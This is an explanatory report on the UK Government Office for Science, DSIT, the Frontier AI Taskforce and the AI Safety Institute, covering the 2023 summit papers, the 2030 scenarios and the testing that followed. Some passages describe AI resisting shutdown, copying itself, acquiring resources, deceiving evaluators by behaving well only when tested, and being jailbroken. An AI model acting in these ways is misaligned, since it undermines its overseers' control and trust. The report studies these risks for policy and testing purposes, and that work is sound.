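# The UK Government Office for Science and its relations with DSIT, the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

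## The advisers, the department and the taskforce in 2023

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) gives the British government scientific advice and studies how the future might turn out. Since 2023 its subjects have included frontier AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made the government's AI policy from early 2023 until a new prime minister broke the department up in July 2026. A team inside DSIT tested the models to find out what they could do. That team started in 2023 as a taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November of that year and took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025.

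The Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) uses the government's definition of "frontier AI", which covers general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. In October 2023 these were mostly foundation models, very large neural networks that developers train once on broad data and then put to many uses. The definition sets no threshold for size or computing power, so the frontier moves whenever a better model comes out, and a system that qualified in 2023 may now fall well short. The definition also excludes narrow systems, such as one that can only design proteins, however dangerous they might be.

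### What GO-Science and its head are for

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) heads GO-Science. Patrick Vallance held the post from 2018 until the spring of 2023, when he was succeeded by Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist who had been chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence. The National Audit Office's *A Short Guide to the Government Office for Science* (2017) describes the office's role as making sure that government decisions draw on the best scientific evidence and on "strategic long-term thinking", which the office's futures work supports. The office's programme of projects follows the GCSA's own priorities, and AI was one of McLean's five in 2023.

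Sources differ slightly on whom the GCSA answers to. The National Audit Office and the UK government's official guide for departments, *Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials*, name the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. *Government chief scientific adviser*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank, adds the Prime Minister. It also says that the post, unlike that of the chief medical officer, has no basis in statute and that no law defines its scope. The adviser's independence therefore rests on convention and the reporting line, and a prime minister could presumably change either without going to Parliament.

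The GCSA has a right to advise the Prime Minister, but three months into her tenure McLean had spent no time one to one with Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister. She told MPs this at a Commons hearing in July 2023, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser* (2023). She had attended Cabinet for an early discussion of AI, and Sunak had come to a meeting of the Council for Science and Technology, an advisory board that the GCSA co-chairs.

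The clearest statement of the limits of the adviser's authority came at the same hearing. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, asked whether the government's response to its consultation on AI regulation would have McLean's confidence. "I can advise them," she replied. "They get to say what they want to say." Clark then asked whether it would be in the public interest for her to be open about advice that officials had chosen to ignore. McLean agreed that the public interest was a very important consideration, but did not promise to publish such advice.

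The words "not a statement of government policy" head the pages of *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. They mean that ministers have not adopted the paper's contents and that nothing in it commits a department to act. They also allow the writers to describe an alarming future without anyone taking it for the government's expectation. The paper still came from within government, since a GO-Science unit wrote it and took its central definition from the government. Advisers were not alone in using such a disclaimer, as DSIT's main discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), has a similar one. The disclaimer is therefore no guide to a paper's influence, which has to be judged by looking for traces of the paper in other people's decisions.

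### An office inside a department

Sunak created DSIT on 7 February 2023 from parts of two older departments, one for business and energy and one for digital, culture, media and sport, along with some functions from the Cabinet Office. GO-Science had been a "semi-autonomous office", in the Institute for Government's words, within the business department, and it moved to DSIT with the rest of the science brief.

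The formal position of the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) in relation to DSIT is hard to establish. Its *Annual Statement of Compliance with the Concordat to Support Research Integrity* (2023), from May 2023, describes the office as a public body that "works with" DSIT and exists to advise the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) lists GO-Science under "Other" among the 15 agencies and arm's length bodies with which DSIT worked, next to the communications regulator Ofcom and a company that provides shared office services.

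GO-Science's budget most likely sat inside the core department's, with DSIT's Permanent Secretary, its top official, answering for it, though the evidence is indirect. The annual report's chart of DSIT's £13.1 billion of spending shows a number of bodies separately but has no entry for GO-Science, and according to a note, the figures for the core department include some entities. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT accounting officer system statement 2024* (2024), which sets out who answers to Parliament for which public funds, does not list GO-Science as a separate body. The department's *DSIT accounting officer system statement 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, just before the break-up, does not list it either. The office's staff also worked within departmental systems. According to the research integrity statement, the business department, and then DSIT,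 supplied quality assurance for GO-Science's analysis, and staff who wanted to raise a concern about research misconduct would have used standard departmental procedures.

The GCSA reported to the Cabinet Secretary, not to DSIT's Permanent Secretary or Secretary of State, so the office could sit in DSIT and still advise every department. When Carol Monaghan, another MP on the committee, asked whether McLean mainly advised DSIT, McLean answered that she advised the Prime Minister and Cabinet ministers "right across".

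Most departments also have their own chief scientific adviser. There were about 20 in 2023, and McLean met them as a group every week. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025), she says that each reports to managers in their own department, with a "dotted line" to her. GO-Science steps in when a question matters a great deal to more than one department, as AI does.

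DSIT needed its own adviser under this system, but in July 2023 it had none. McLean told the committee that the department "desperately" needed one and that the advertisement was about to go out. Chris Johnson had been in post for seven months when he gave evidence as DSIT's adviser in January 2025. The vacancy may help to explain why McLean worked so closely with DSIT's Office for Artificial Intelligence, which handled AI regulation. She described their contact as "close on daily".

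On AI, GO-Science's host was also the department whose policy its advice concerned, an awkwardness that would not arise with, say, advice on animal disease. No public evidence suggests that DSIT put pressure on the office, and the reporting line exists partly to prevent that. But the two worked closely together, and an outsider cannot easily tell how far the office challenged DSIT's policy and how far it helped to draft it. The white paper on AI regulation is a clearer case. DSIT published it at the end of March 2023, days before McLean took up her post, and she told the committee that she had not contributed to it.

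GO-Science has since moved again, to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to its GOV.UK record as updated in August 2026.

### The taskforce

The government announced the testing team in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding. According to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, its brief was to carry out AI safety research and advise ministers on the technology's risks and opportunities. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became chair in June. The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Its *First progress report* (2023) attributes the new name to the risks the most advanced systems might pose, above all in cyberattack and biology, and defines the mission as building a research team that can evaluate those risks. The report argues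 that without a neutral tester, AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

According to the report, the taskforce was functionally part of DSIT. The department's Permanent Secretary was its accounting officer, DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for it, and the usual Treasury controls and rules on conflicts of interest applied. It therefore belonged to the department more firmly than GO-Science did. The one unusual feature was that its chair, Hogarth, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the DSIT Secretary of State. DSIT's ministers also drew on the taskforce's work openly. In a September 2023 statement on the UK Parliament website, the Secretary of State explained to MPs how the government's approach to regulation would evolve, and said that work through the taskforce offered "vital insights" into the dangers of frontier models.

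Hogarth wrote the two progress reports like a founder's letters to investors, and they are the main record of what the taskforce built. GOV.UK lists both as independent reports, but Hogarth was describing his own team, so they deserve the same caution as any organisation's account of its own success.

The taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and had three years' experience. By 7 September the total was over 50 years. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), dated 30 October, puts it at 150. Recruits included Yarin Gal from Oxford as research director and Jade Leung from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The measure is slightly odd, since one veteran can count for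 as much as several junior engineers, and neither progress report gives a headcount. After nearly a year of work, the AI Safety Institute (2024) counted more than 30 technical researchers.

In September Hogarth wrote that leading companies had "already committed" to giving the taskforce deep access to their models. The October report repeats that several firms made this commitment in June, but adds that the taskforce had been working with them since then to secure the access, which suggests that they were still negotiating. Neither report names a model that the companies had handed over, or says how deep the access went. Depth matters because a tester who can only type questions into a finished product learns much less than one who can also examine a model before release or with its safeguards off.

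The taskforce also worked with the data science team at 10 Downing Street to give its researchers the computing power they needed at the start. It supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that would have thousands of specialised chips but had not yet been built in October 2023.

The taskforce had 11 outside partners by the end of October. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on the overlap between AI and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research worked on models that might deceive their developers. For the first day of the summit, the taskforce and these partners prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Days before the second report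 appeared, Sunak had announced that the taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute.

GO-Science's closest thing to a formal link with the taskforce was Alex van Someren, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, who sat on its advisory board. The other members included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. McLean considered van Someren a colleague and credited him with the idea of a group of chief scientific advisers for biological security. But the report presents him as a national security figure, and nothing in it suggests that he represented GO-Science on the board.

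McLean was not among the seven initial members. She had told the committee in July that she would make sure the taskforce had "breadth and depth of expertise" behind it and would give it "constructive challenge", but this was a statement of intent and did not describe a formal role. Neither progress report mentions GO-Science or the GCSA, and no public document appears to give either of them a formal role in the taskforce. They may well have talked often with the taskforce through ordinary contact between officials, which leaves little record.

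### Foresight and evaluation

The two bodies also did different kinds of work. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to test policy against each one. Evaluation tests an actual model to see what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. McLean gave the committee a good reason for evaluation when she said that the developers of the latest models had been surprised by how capable the models were. Engineers normally know what a system will do before they switch it on, but when they don't, someone has to test it to find out.

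One concern is that AI will help people break into computer systems. To test this, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, which might include finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, and using that access to reach a second machine. The model attempts each task several times and the evaluator records which ones it completes, perhaps repeating the exercise with the safeguards removed. The result is narrow, but another team with the same model and tasks can check it. It dates quickly, because the next model may do better. It also doesn't show whether an attack would bring down a real hospital's network, because that depends on how well the hospital defends it.

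A foresight team can suppose, without specifying the model, that by some future year attackers have gained more from AI than defenders have, and then work through what a government would face. Small firms and local councils might suffer first, insurers might stop covering them, and ministers might find they lacked a power they needed. The team then supposes that defenders have gained more, and checks whether the same policies still make sense. The exercise succeeds if it exposes a policy that works in only one of the futures. The scenarios aren't meant as forecasts, and no experiment can confirm them.

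According to the Government Office for Science (2023), its frontier AI paper drew on desk research and on discussions with more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The taskforce spent those months hiring people who could run experiments. In principle, each body could have used the other's results. If models began to complete harder attack tasks, a foresight team would have reason to treat the scenario in which attackers are ahead as more pressing. Evaluators might learn from the foresight work that the damage would fall on small organisations, and so test attacks on cheap, badly maintained systems as well as hard targets. Neither of the taskforce's reports describes a routine for passing findings in either direction.

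## The papers written for the Bletchley summit, April to November 2023

On 25 October 2023 the British government published three papers on frontier AI. They served as background for discussion a week later at the AI Safety Summit, where ministers, researchers and AI companies met at Bletchley Park. The papers had different writers and addressed different questions, and only one came from GO-Science, but the government's accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presents them as parts of a single report.

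### Who wrote what

DSIT wrote the main discussion paper, now on GOV.UK as the UK government's *Frontier AI*, to explain why the government thought AI risk needed more research. It drew on published studies, industry data and surveys of forecasters. The computing power used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, and each year better algorithms had roughly halved the computing power needed for a given result. DSIT therefore expected rapid progress to continue for several years. It sorted the dangers into harms to society, deliberate misuse and loss of human control, and acknowledged that it had concentrated on the evidence for risks.

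Eight outside experts commented on DSIT's draft but did not endorse the result. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, also sat on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board. They are the clearest public link between the main paper and the taskforce, but nothing on record shows what they changed. Another reviewer, Arvind Narayanan, is a computer scientist known for his criticism of exaggerated claims about AI, so the panel did not consist only of people worried about catastrophe.

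Annex B, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, names no author. It assesses how generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video, would help criminals, terrorists and others who wished to do harm over the next 18 months or so. It draws on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion, and leaves out military uses. It predicts that generative AI will amplify existing threats more than create new ones, and that the most pressing will be cyberattacks, fraud and other digital crime. It also says it was "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, which means a chance of 25% to 35% on the British intelligence analysts' scale included in the paper.

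GO-Science wrote Annex A, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which looks furthest ahead, to 2030. GO-Science in effect thanks its 50 or so experts for working to "often unreasonable" deadlines. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; staff of OpenAI and Anthropic; and many British academics. The list also includes Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, who sat on the taskforce's board, and John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York who also reviewed DSIT's paper. Officials from DSIT and GCHQ contributed, but GO-Science does not list intelligence assessments among its sources.

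The three sets of writers clearly saw some of each other's work. DSIT refers readers to Annex A for more detail on what the models could do, and GO-Science refers them to Annex B for current risks. DSIT's paper and Annex B also share most of a sentence about "larger scale cyber intrusion", and DSIT's chapter on loss of control has a sentence very close to one in Annex A. The matching sentences do not show who borrowed from whom, but the referral to Annex A shows that DSIT openly relied on GO-Science's account of the technology.

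### What the models could do

GO-Science found the models of autumn 2023 impressive but unreliable. It noted in Annex A that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reportedly scored in the top 11% on the maths part of an American university entrance test but in the bottom 20% on a harder school competition. According to an unverified blog, AutoGPT, a program that had a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out, had built an app by itself, but other users found that it often got stuck in a loop.

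Experts disagreed about whether such models reasoned or only matched patterns in their training data. Models planned less well when researchers gave the key items in a problem random names. This was some evidence for pattern matching, because renaming the items should not affect a system that understood the problem. GO-Science added that the distinction may not matter much if the ability carries over to other kinds of task.

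GO-Science thought AI would almost certainly keep improving if developers could still get data, computing power, money and skilled staff, but it did not predict which abilities would arrive when. Experts' estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. GO-Science warned that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in saying so. It also considered the debate about AGI largely irrelevant, because a model could be dangerous at some tasks while performing far worse than people at others.

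Besides misuse and loss of control over AI, its list of dangers includes some that could arise from ordinary use. A well-meaning user could apply a model to a job it does badly, several AI systems could interact in ways nobody foresaw, or people could come to rely on AI so heavily that they could not withdraw it. Public concern could also prevent society from getting the benefits. GO-Science argued that work on present-day harms was good preparation for some later ones, and that concentrating on unpredictable future risks instead of clear current ones would be inefficient.

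Its main criticism concerned measurement. Experts broadly agreed on which abilities were most worrying, including acting autonomously, evading shutdown and self-improvement, but they had no agreed tests for them. Qualities that might make a model safer, such as being easy to control, were just as hard to measure. Developers carried out the most extensive evaluations themselves, with little peer review, and a model whose training data included the test questions would get an inflated score.

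The taskforce existed to fill this gap, and GO-Science's list of worrying abilities would have been a reasonable plan for its first tests. No public document appears to show that the taskforce used the list. Its partner ARC Evals already had tests for self-copying, so the evaluators had little need for GO-Science to suggest the idea.

### The case for taking existential risk seriously

Annex A made headlines for a cautious sentence. GO-Science wrote that, because the future of AI was so uncertain, there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat (human extinction or the collapse of society) from a future frontier system. To pose this threat, the system would have to be misaligned, which roughly means that it pursues its objective in ways its makers did not intend, or people would have to misuse it or fail to control it.

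This is a weak argument, because evidence can fail to rule out a danger whether its probability is one in ten or one in a million, and GO-Science gave no estimate of its own. It reported that many experts thought the likelihood very low and saw few plausible routes to such an outcome. The paper's summary describes the outcome as "highly unlikely", which means 10% to 20% on the intelligence analysts' scale that GO-Science printed at the back. GO-Science was reporting other people's opinions and probably did not intend that reading, since the scale has a lower category, "remote chance", for anything up to 5%. But a reader who used the scale would be far more alarmed than the rest of the paper warrants.

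The conditions GO-Science attached are more useful, because evaluators and regulators can look for them. A system would need control over something with very large effects, such as weapons or financial systems, whether it seized that control or people handed it over. It would need to be able to manipulate those systems while defeating their safeguards. According to the summary, it would also have to stop people switching it off.

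GO-Science describes three ways this might happen. A highly autonomous, self-improving system could pursue its goal in a way that harms people, and resist correction. One company could get so far ahead of its rivals that its model ends up running many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. Or people could gradually hand over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on software they do not fully understand.

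The condition about switching off properly applies to the runaway system. If a country could no longer run its electricity grid without a certain model, its engineers might not dare to turn the model off, even though it did nothing to stop them. The summary omits this distinction, which the body of the paper makes.

Experts also disagreed about the remedies. Some thought developers could build reliable shutdown systems, while others doubted it, partly because nobody knew whether future models would acquire a goal of avoiding shutdown. It was also unclear whether the worrying abilities would appear only if someone designed them or could emerge by themselves as models grew. If they could emerge without being designed, a legal ban on building them would do little to prevent them.

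According to DSIT's chapter on loss of control, an AI system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The paper goes further than Annex A in presenting early signs of that capability. In one study it cites, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with that side considerably more often. This is evidence of influence over people, which is far less than control of a weapons system. DSIT called the catastrophic version of the risk hypothetical and hotly disputed.

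### From 32 futures to five

GO-Science dealt with this uncertainty by writing five scenarios for 2030. Annex A contains short versions. The full report, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), became public in 2025. It explains how the team developed the scenarios with help from more than 70 experts across the two papers.

The team began with 27 factors that might shape the future of AI and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which were both important and highly uncertain. These were the capability of AI systems, who owns and can access them, how safe they are, how much people use them, and the geopolitical context. The team then wrote two extreme outcomes for each. For capability, one extreme was AI that improves gradually and still needs human oversight, and the other was an early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself.

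Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 possible futures. To narrow these down, the team compared each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, and looked for implausible or incoherent combinations. The method is quick because each rejected pair rules out eight futures, one for every combination of the remaining three uncertainties. Thirteen futures remained, and experts voted on them to help the team choose five.

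The team wanted a diverse and interesting set of scenarios, so the vote did not show which futures were most likely. GO-Science attached no probabilities to the scenarios. It then restored some of the detail that the two-way choices had removed, and scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
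|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Open access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine existing systems into highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. Some of these agents hijack data and computing power to reach their goals. Attacks on infrastructure increase, and by 2030 the intelligence services are learning of terrorist groups that hope to make biological weapons. Academics are also using the new tools to make rapid discoveries.

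In the scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce, large technology companies sell capable but fairly narrow systems that automate work in fields such as accounting and transport, and the public turns against them as unemployment and poverty rise. The systems do not go rogue, and the scenario has the highest safety score of the five because "safety" here means that systems do what their operators expect, which can include replacing staff.

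In the AI "Wild West" scenario, many suppliers, some of them in authoritarian states, produce a large number of moderately capable systems. Criminals clone voices and faces for fraud, and the authorities cannot keep up with the volume.

In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a big laboratory launches a system it calls an AGI. The system passes the agreed checks and most people like using AI, but the evaluators cannot tell whether the system is well behaved or only behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested. In AI Disappoints, progress slows, businesses struggle to use the tools, and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

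The GO-Science team worked fast to be ready for the summit, and GO-Science acknowledged that it might have missed evidence or perspectives and that parts of the scenarios would soon be out of date. Participants in a small public consultation on the scenarios put safety above capability, but the consultation was also quicker than GO-Science would have liked.

GO-Science set the other limits deliberately. The scenarios contain no new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy to each and see how it performs. GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. It also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought such a future would require the policies it had excluded.

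That is defensible for a stress test, but it limits how departments can use the scenarios. Global cooperation never scores above 3, so a department could find out whether its plans survive a lack of cooperation, but not what it should do with a great deal of it. The team suggested a separate exercise for that purpose, in which officials describe the future they want and work backwards. According to its *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science kept the method when it revised the scenarios in 2026, but used six uncertainties.

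### How scientists and the press responded

Scientists commented within hours of Sunak's speech on 26 October, which accompanied the papers. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* collected about two dozen responses. Many dealt more with the speech than with the papers, and few contributors can have had time to read all three papers closely.

DSIT had cited work on biological attacks by Nicole Wheeler, who studies microbiology and infection at the University of Birmingham. She thought the risks were "not over-hyped" and wanted safeguards well before anyone was sure superintelligence was near. But she thought frontier models were then less dangerous in biology than models built for specific biological tasks, which the government's definition of frontier AI excludes. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey called the report a good summary and said nobody yet knew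 how to align powerful AI with human interests.

Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath made the most substantial scientific objection. His team had found that the apparently new abilities of large language models came from a combination of following examples in a prompt, memory and fluency in language. He concluded that the models had no hidden reasoning ability that might turn dangerous, and that talk of an existential threat distracted from real problems such as fake news and fraud.

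Annex A includes this explanation. GO-Science partly answered it by arguing that an ability that proves reliable in many uses may be evidence that current designs can form part of a much more general system, however that ability arose. If Madabushi's finding is right, it would weaken the case for expecting sudden surprises as models grow. It would have less bearing on the scenario in which people hand critical systems over to AI too readily, since that doesn't require hidden abilities.

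Mike Cook of King's College London also thought that talk of extinction distracted from current harms, and he saw the influence of private companies in the government's message. GO-Science had warned about neglecting near-term risks and about the commercial motives behind predictions of AGI. But it discussed current harms only briefly and referred readers elsewhere for detail, so someone who read only Annex A could fairly share Cook's impression.

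Others thought the balance better than they had feared. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved to find more attention to near-term risks, though he called the neglect of environmental impact "a huge oversight". Annex A mentions energy use, but only in passing. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton also saw a shift away from existential risk, but thought there was still too much about language models.

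Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London praised the papers' summary of the research and considered extinction far less likely than disruption to jobs. She wanted more academics involved, especially from language technology and social science. She declared that she had advised GO-Science on its paper, so her praise is less independent, but her criticism carries rather more weight. GO-Science had acknowledged that more behavioural and social science would have improved the work.

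The Science Media Centre's headline credited the discussion paper to GO-Science, although the page links to DSIT's paper. News organisations made similar mistakes. The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* described a single GO-Science paper "based on sources including UK intelligence", a description that fits none of the three papers. It quoted Annex A on existential risk and then turned to DSIT's list of useful tasks as though both came from the same document.

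City AM's *No10* attributed the warning to Downing Street in its headline. It also reported that experts in GO-Science considered the threat highly unlikely, but GO-Science had only reported the view of many outside experts. The Big Issue's *AI may be coming for your job* credited all three documents to the government's AI taskforce. It also presented "increased unemployment and poverty" as a research finding, though the phrase came from GO-Science's workforce scenario, one of five possible futures it described.

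The UK government's press release contributed to the reporters' error. Its opening lines announced a single report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments", and only further down did it separate the parts and name GO-Science as the source of one. This made GO-Science's most speculative passages appear to be backed by secret intelligence, which GO-Science had never claimed.

### Traces at the summit

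Delegates discussed the risks in eight roundtables on 1 November, and the UK government published the main points from each as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The summary of the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, matches the papers most closely. It includes GO-Science's sentence on existential risk almost word for word, including the phrase "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". Someone probably copied the sentence from Annex A or from a briefing that used it, but the summary cites no source.

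The same summary also contains points that GO-Science did not write. It states without qualification that current models posed no existential risk, and it raises the possibility of restricting frontier AI development, or even pausing some of it. Annex A proposes no such policy. If the sentence from Annex A did reach the roundtable, it served as an agreed description of the uncertainty, and the delegates worked out for themselves what might follow.

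The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the discussion paper as an initial step towards a shared understanding of the risks, and does not single out either annex at that point. Participants agreed to support a further report on the state of the science. DSIT commissioned Bengio, who had reviewed its paper and advised the taskforce, to chair the group writing this international assessment.

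McLean chaired the roundtable on what scientists should do. According to the UK government's summary, the group called AI safety a "sociotechnical challenge", as GO-Science had, and asked for off switches that nobody could remove. Both ideas were common among researchers, and McLean ran the office that had written Annex A, so the overlap proves little about the paper's influence. The group also discussed the lack of measures. It thought that AI companies should be responsible for showing that their products were safe, and that scientists should design the tests.

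## Testing at the institute and the delayed scenarios, November 2023 to December 2025

In November 2023 the government turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body for testing AI models. The institute kept the taskforce's research team, its advisory board and Hogarth as chair. According to the founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up the country's AI capabilities, stayed with the department's policy teams. The institute therefore had a narrower brief than the taskforce, but its funding was more secure because DSIT promised to repeat the 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

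DSIT gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The evaluations would cover four areas:

- help that a model might give to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon
- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs
- the strength of a model's safeguards
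- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

Some of the research would go into improving the tests, since a tester who fails to draw out a model's full abilities will underestimate them. Companies would share information voluntarily. DSIT hoped the institute could act as a go-between for them, because competition law and commercial secrecy limit what they can tell one another.

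DSIT decided that the institute would not regulate AI, set regulatory policy, declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute would pass its findings to policymakers, including a new DSIT team called the Central AI Risk Function.

The institute's founding document does not mention GO-Science. In it, DSIT said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This closely resembles the aim of foresight, but DSIT meant to achieve it by measuring models. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State, wrote in her foreword that the institute would move the discussion on from the "speculative and philosophical". DSIT referred readers to its own discussion paper for an account of the risks, rather than to GO-Science's annex.

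The institute's scope was wider than the government's definition of frontier AI. It could also test narrow systems with a high potential for harm, such as the specialised biology models that had worried Nicole Wheeler.

### Testing before release

Nine AI companies agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models before and after release. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had started testing models before release, according to Hogarth's *Third progress report* (2024). Testing before release lets a company strengthen a model's safeguards or delay its launch before the public can misuse it. The institute needed the company's cooperation for this, though it could test a model already on sale without permission.

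The first published results followed in May. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) summarises tests run in April on models that were already public. The testers found that models could supply some knowledge that can be used for both good and harm. Even basic jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, defeated the safeguards.

The institute also released Inspect, its testing software, free for anyone to use. Inspect lets a tester set a model tasks and score its attempts, so a university or another government can repeat an evaluation on a different model and compare the results. This partly fixes the lack of peer review that GO-Science had complained about in Annex A, though that may not have been the institute's reason for releasing it.

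In November 2024, Oliver Ilott, the institute's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it on testing, and other governments and some leading developers were using Inspect. Ilott and Leung stressed that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that some results were too sensitive to publish. Outsiders therefore had to take much of the work on trust. The government also planned to give the institute a basis in law, which the GCSA's post has never had.

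### The international report

The institute also supplied most of the staff for the scientific report that delegates at Bletchley had agreed to support. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the report and published it in DSIT's research series. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The full version, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96. It lists a secretariat of ten people, eight from the institute and two from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec.

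The report had a lot of British involvement for an international one, and Bengio also sat on the institute's advisory board. But he wrote that the government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and the writers had full discretion over the content. A panel nominated mainly by 30 governments commented on the drafts. The report reviews existing research and recommends no policies, so it did not duplicate the institute's tests or GO-Science's scenarios.

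McLean was the British member of that panel for the interim report. Her membership is the clearest formal link on record between GO-Science's head and the institute's work in this period, since the panel helped to set the report's scope and then commented on the full draft. By January 2025 Chris Johnson, DSIT's chief scientific adviser, had taken her place. He had started at DSIT in about June 2024, just after the interim report came out, so McLean may only have been filling in while the department had no adviser.

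Her seat on the panel does not show that Bengio's writers used GO-Science's papers. GO-Science is not among the organisations thanked in either version. References 41 to 201 in the interim report, which cover much of its material on capabilities and testing, include no GO-Science papers, though either version could cite one elsewhere. However, John McDermid and Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who heads Loughborough University, advised both GO-Science on its scenarios and Bengio on his report.

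### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Secretary of State in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said DSIT was dealing with those subjects through other programmes. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

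Kyle played down the change. He promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament, he said the name better matched priorities the team had always had. That is only partly right, because in 2023 DSIT had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in the institute's planned tests and had suggested that it might build tools for finding bias in training data. But Hogarth's outline of the testing programme in February 2024 did not mention bias, so the subject may have become a lower priority for the institute a year before Kyle removed it.

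Critics saw a bigger shift. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety'" and towards national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of AI in defence. However, at the end of 2025 the institute was still publishing research on social questions such as political persuasion and people's emotional dependence on chatbots.

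### Two years of test results

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest public account of the testing. It draws on work with more than 30 models over two years. The institute's simplest method is a large set of questions with automatic marking. In longer tasks a model has to write a complete laboratory procedure, for example, and in agent tasks it acts by itself in a simulated environment, such as a computer network. Experts also try to break the safeguards by hand. In "uplift" studies, some people attempt a task with an AI model and others with only the internet, to measure how much the model helps.

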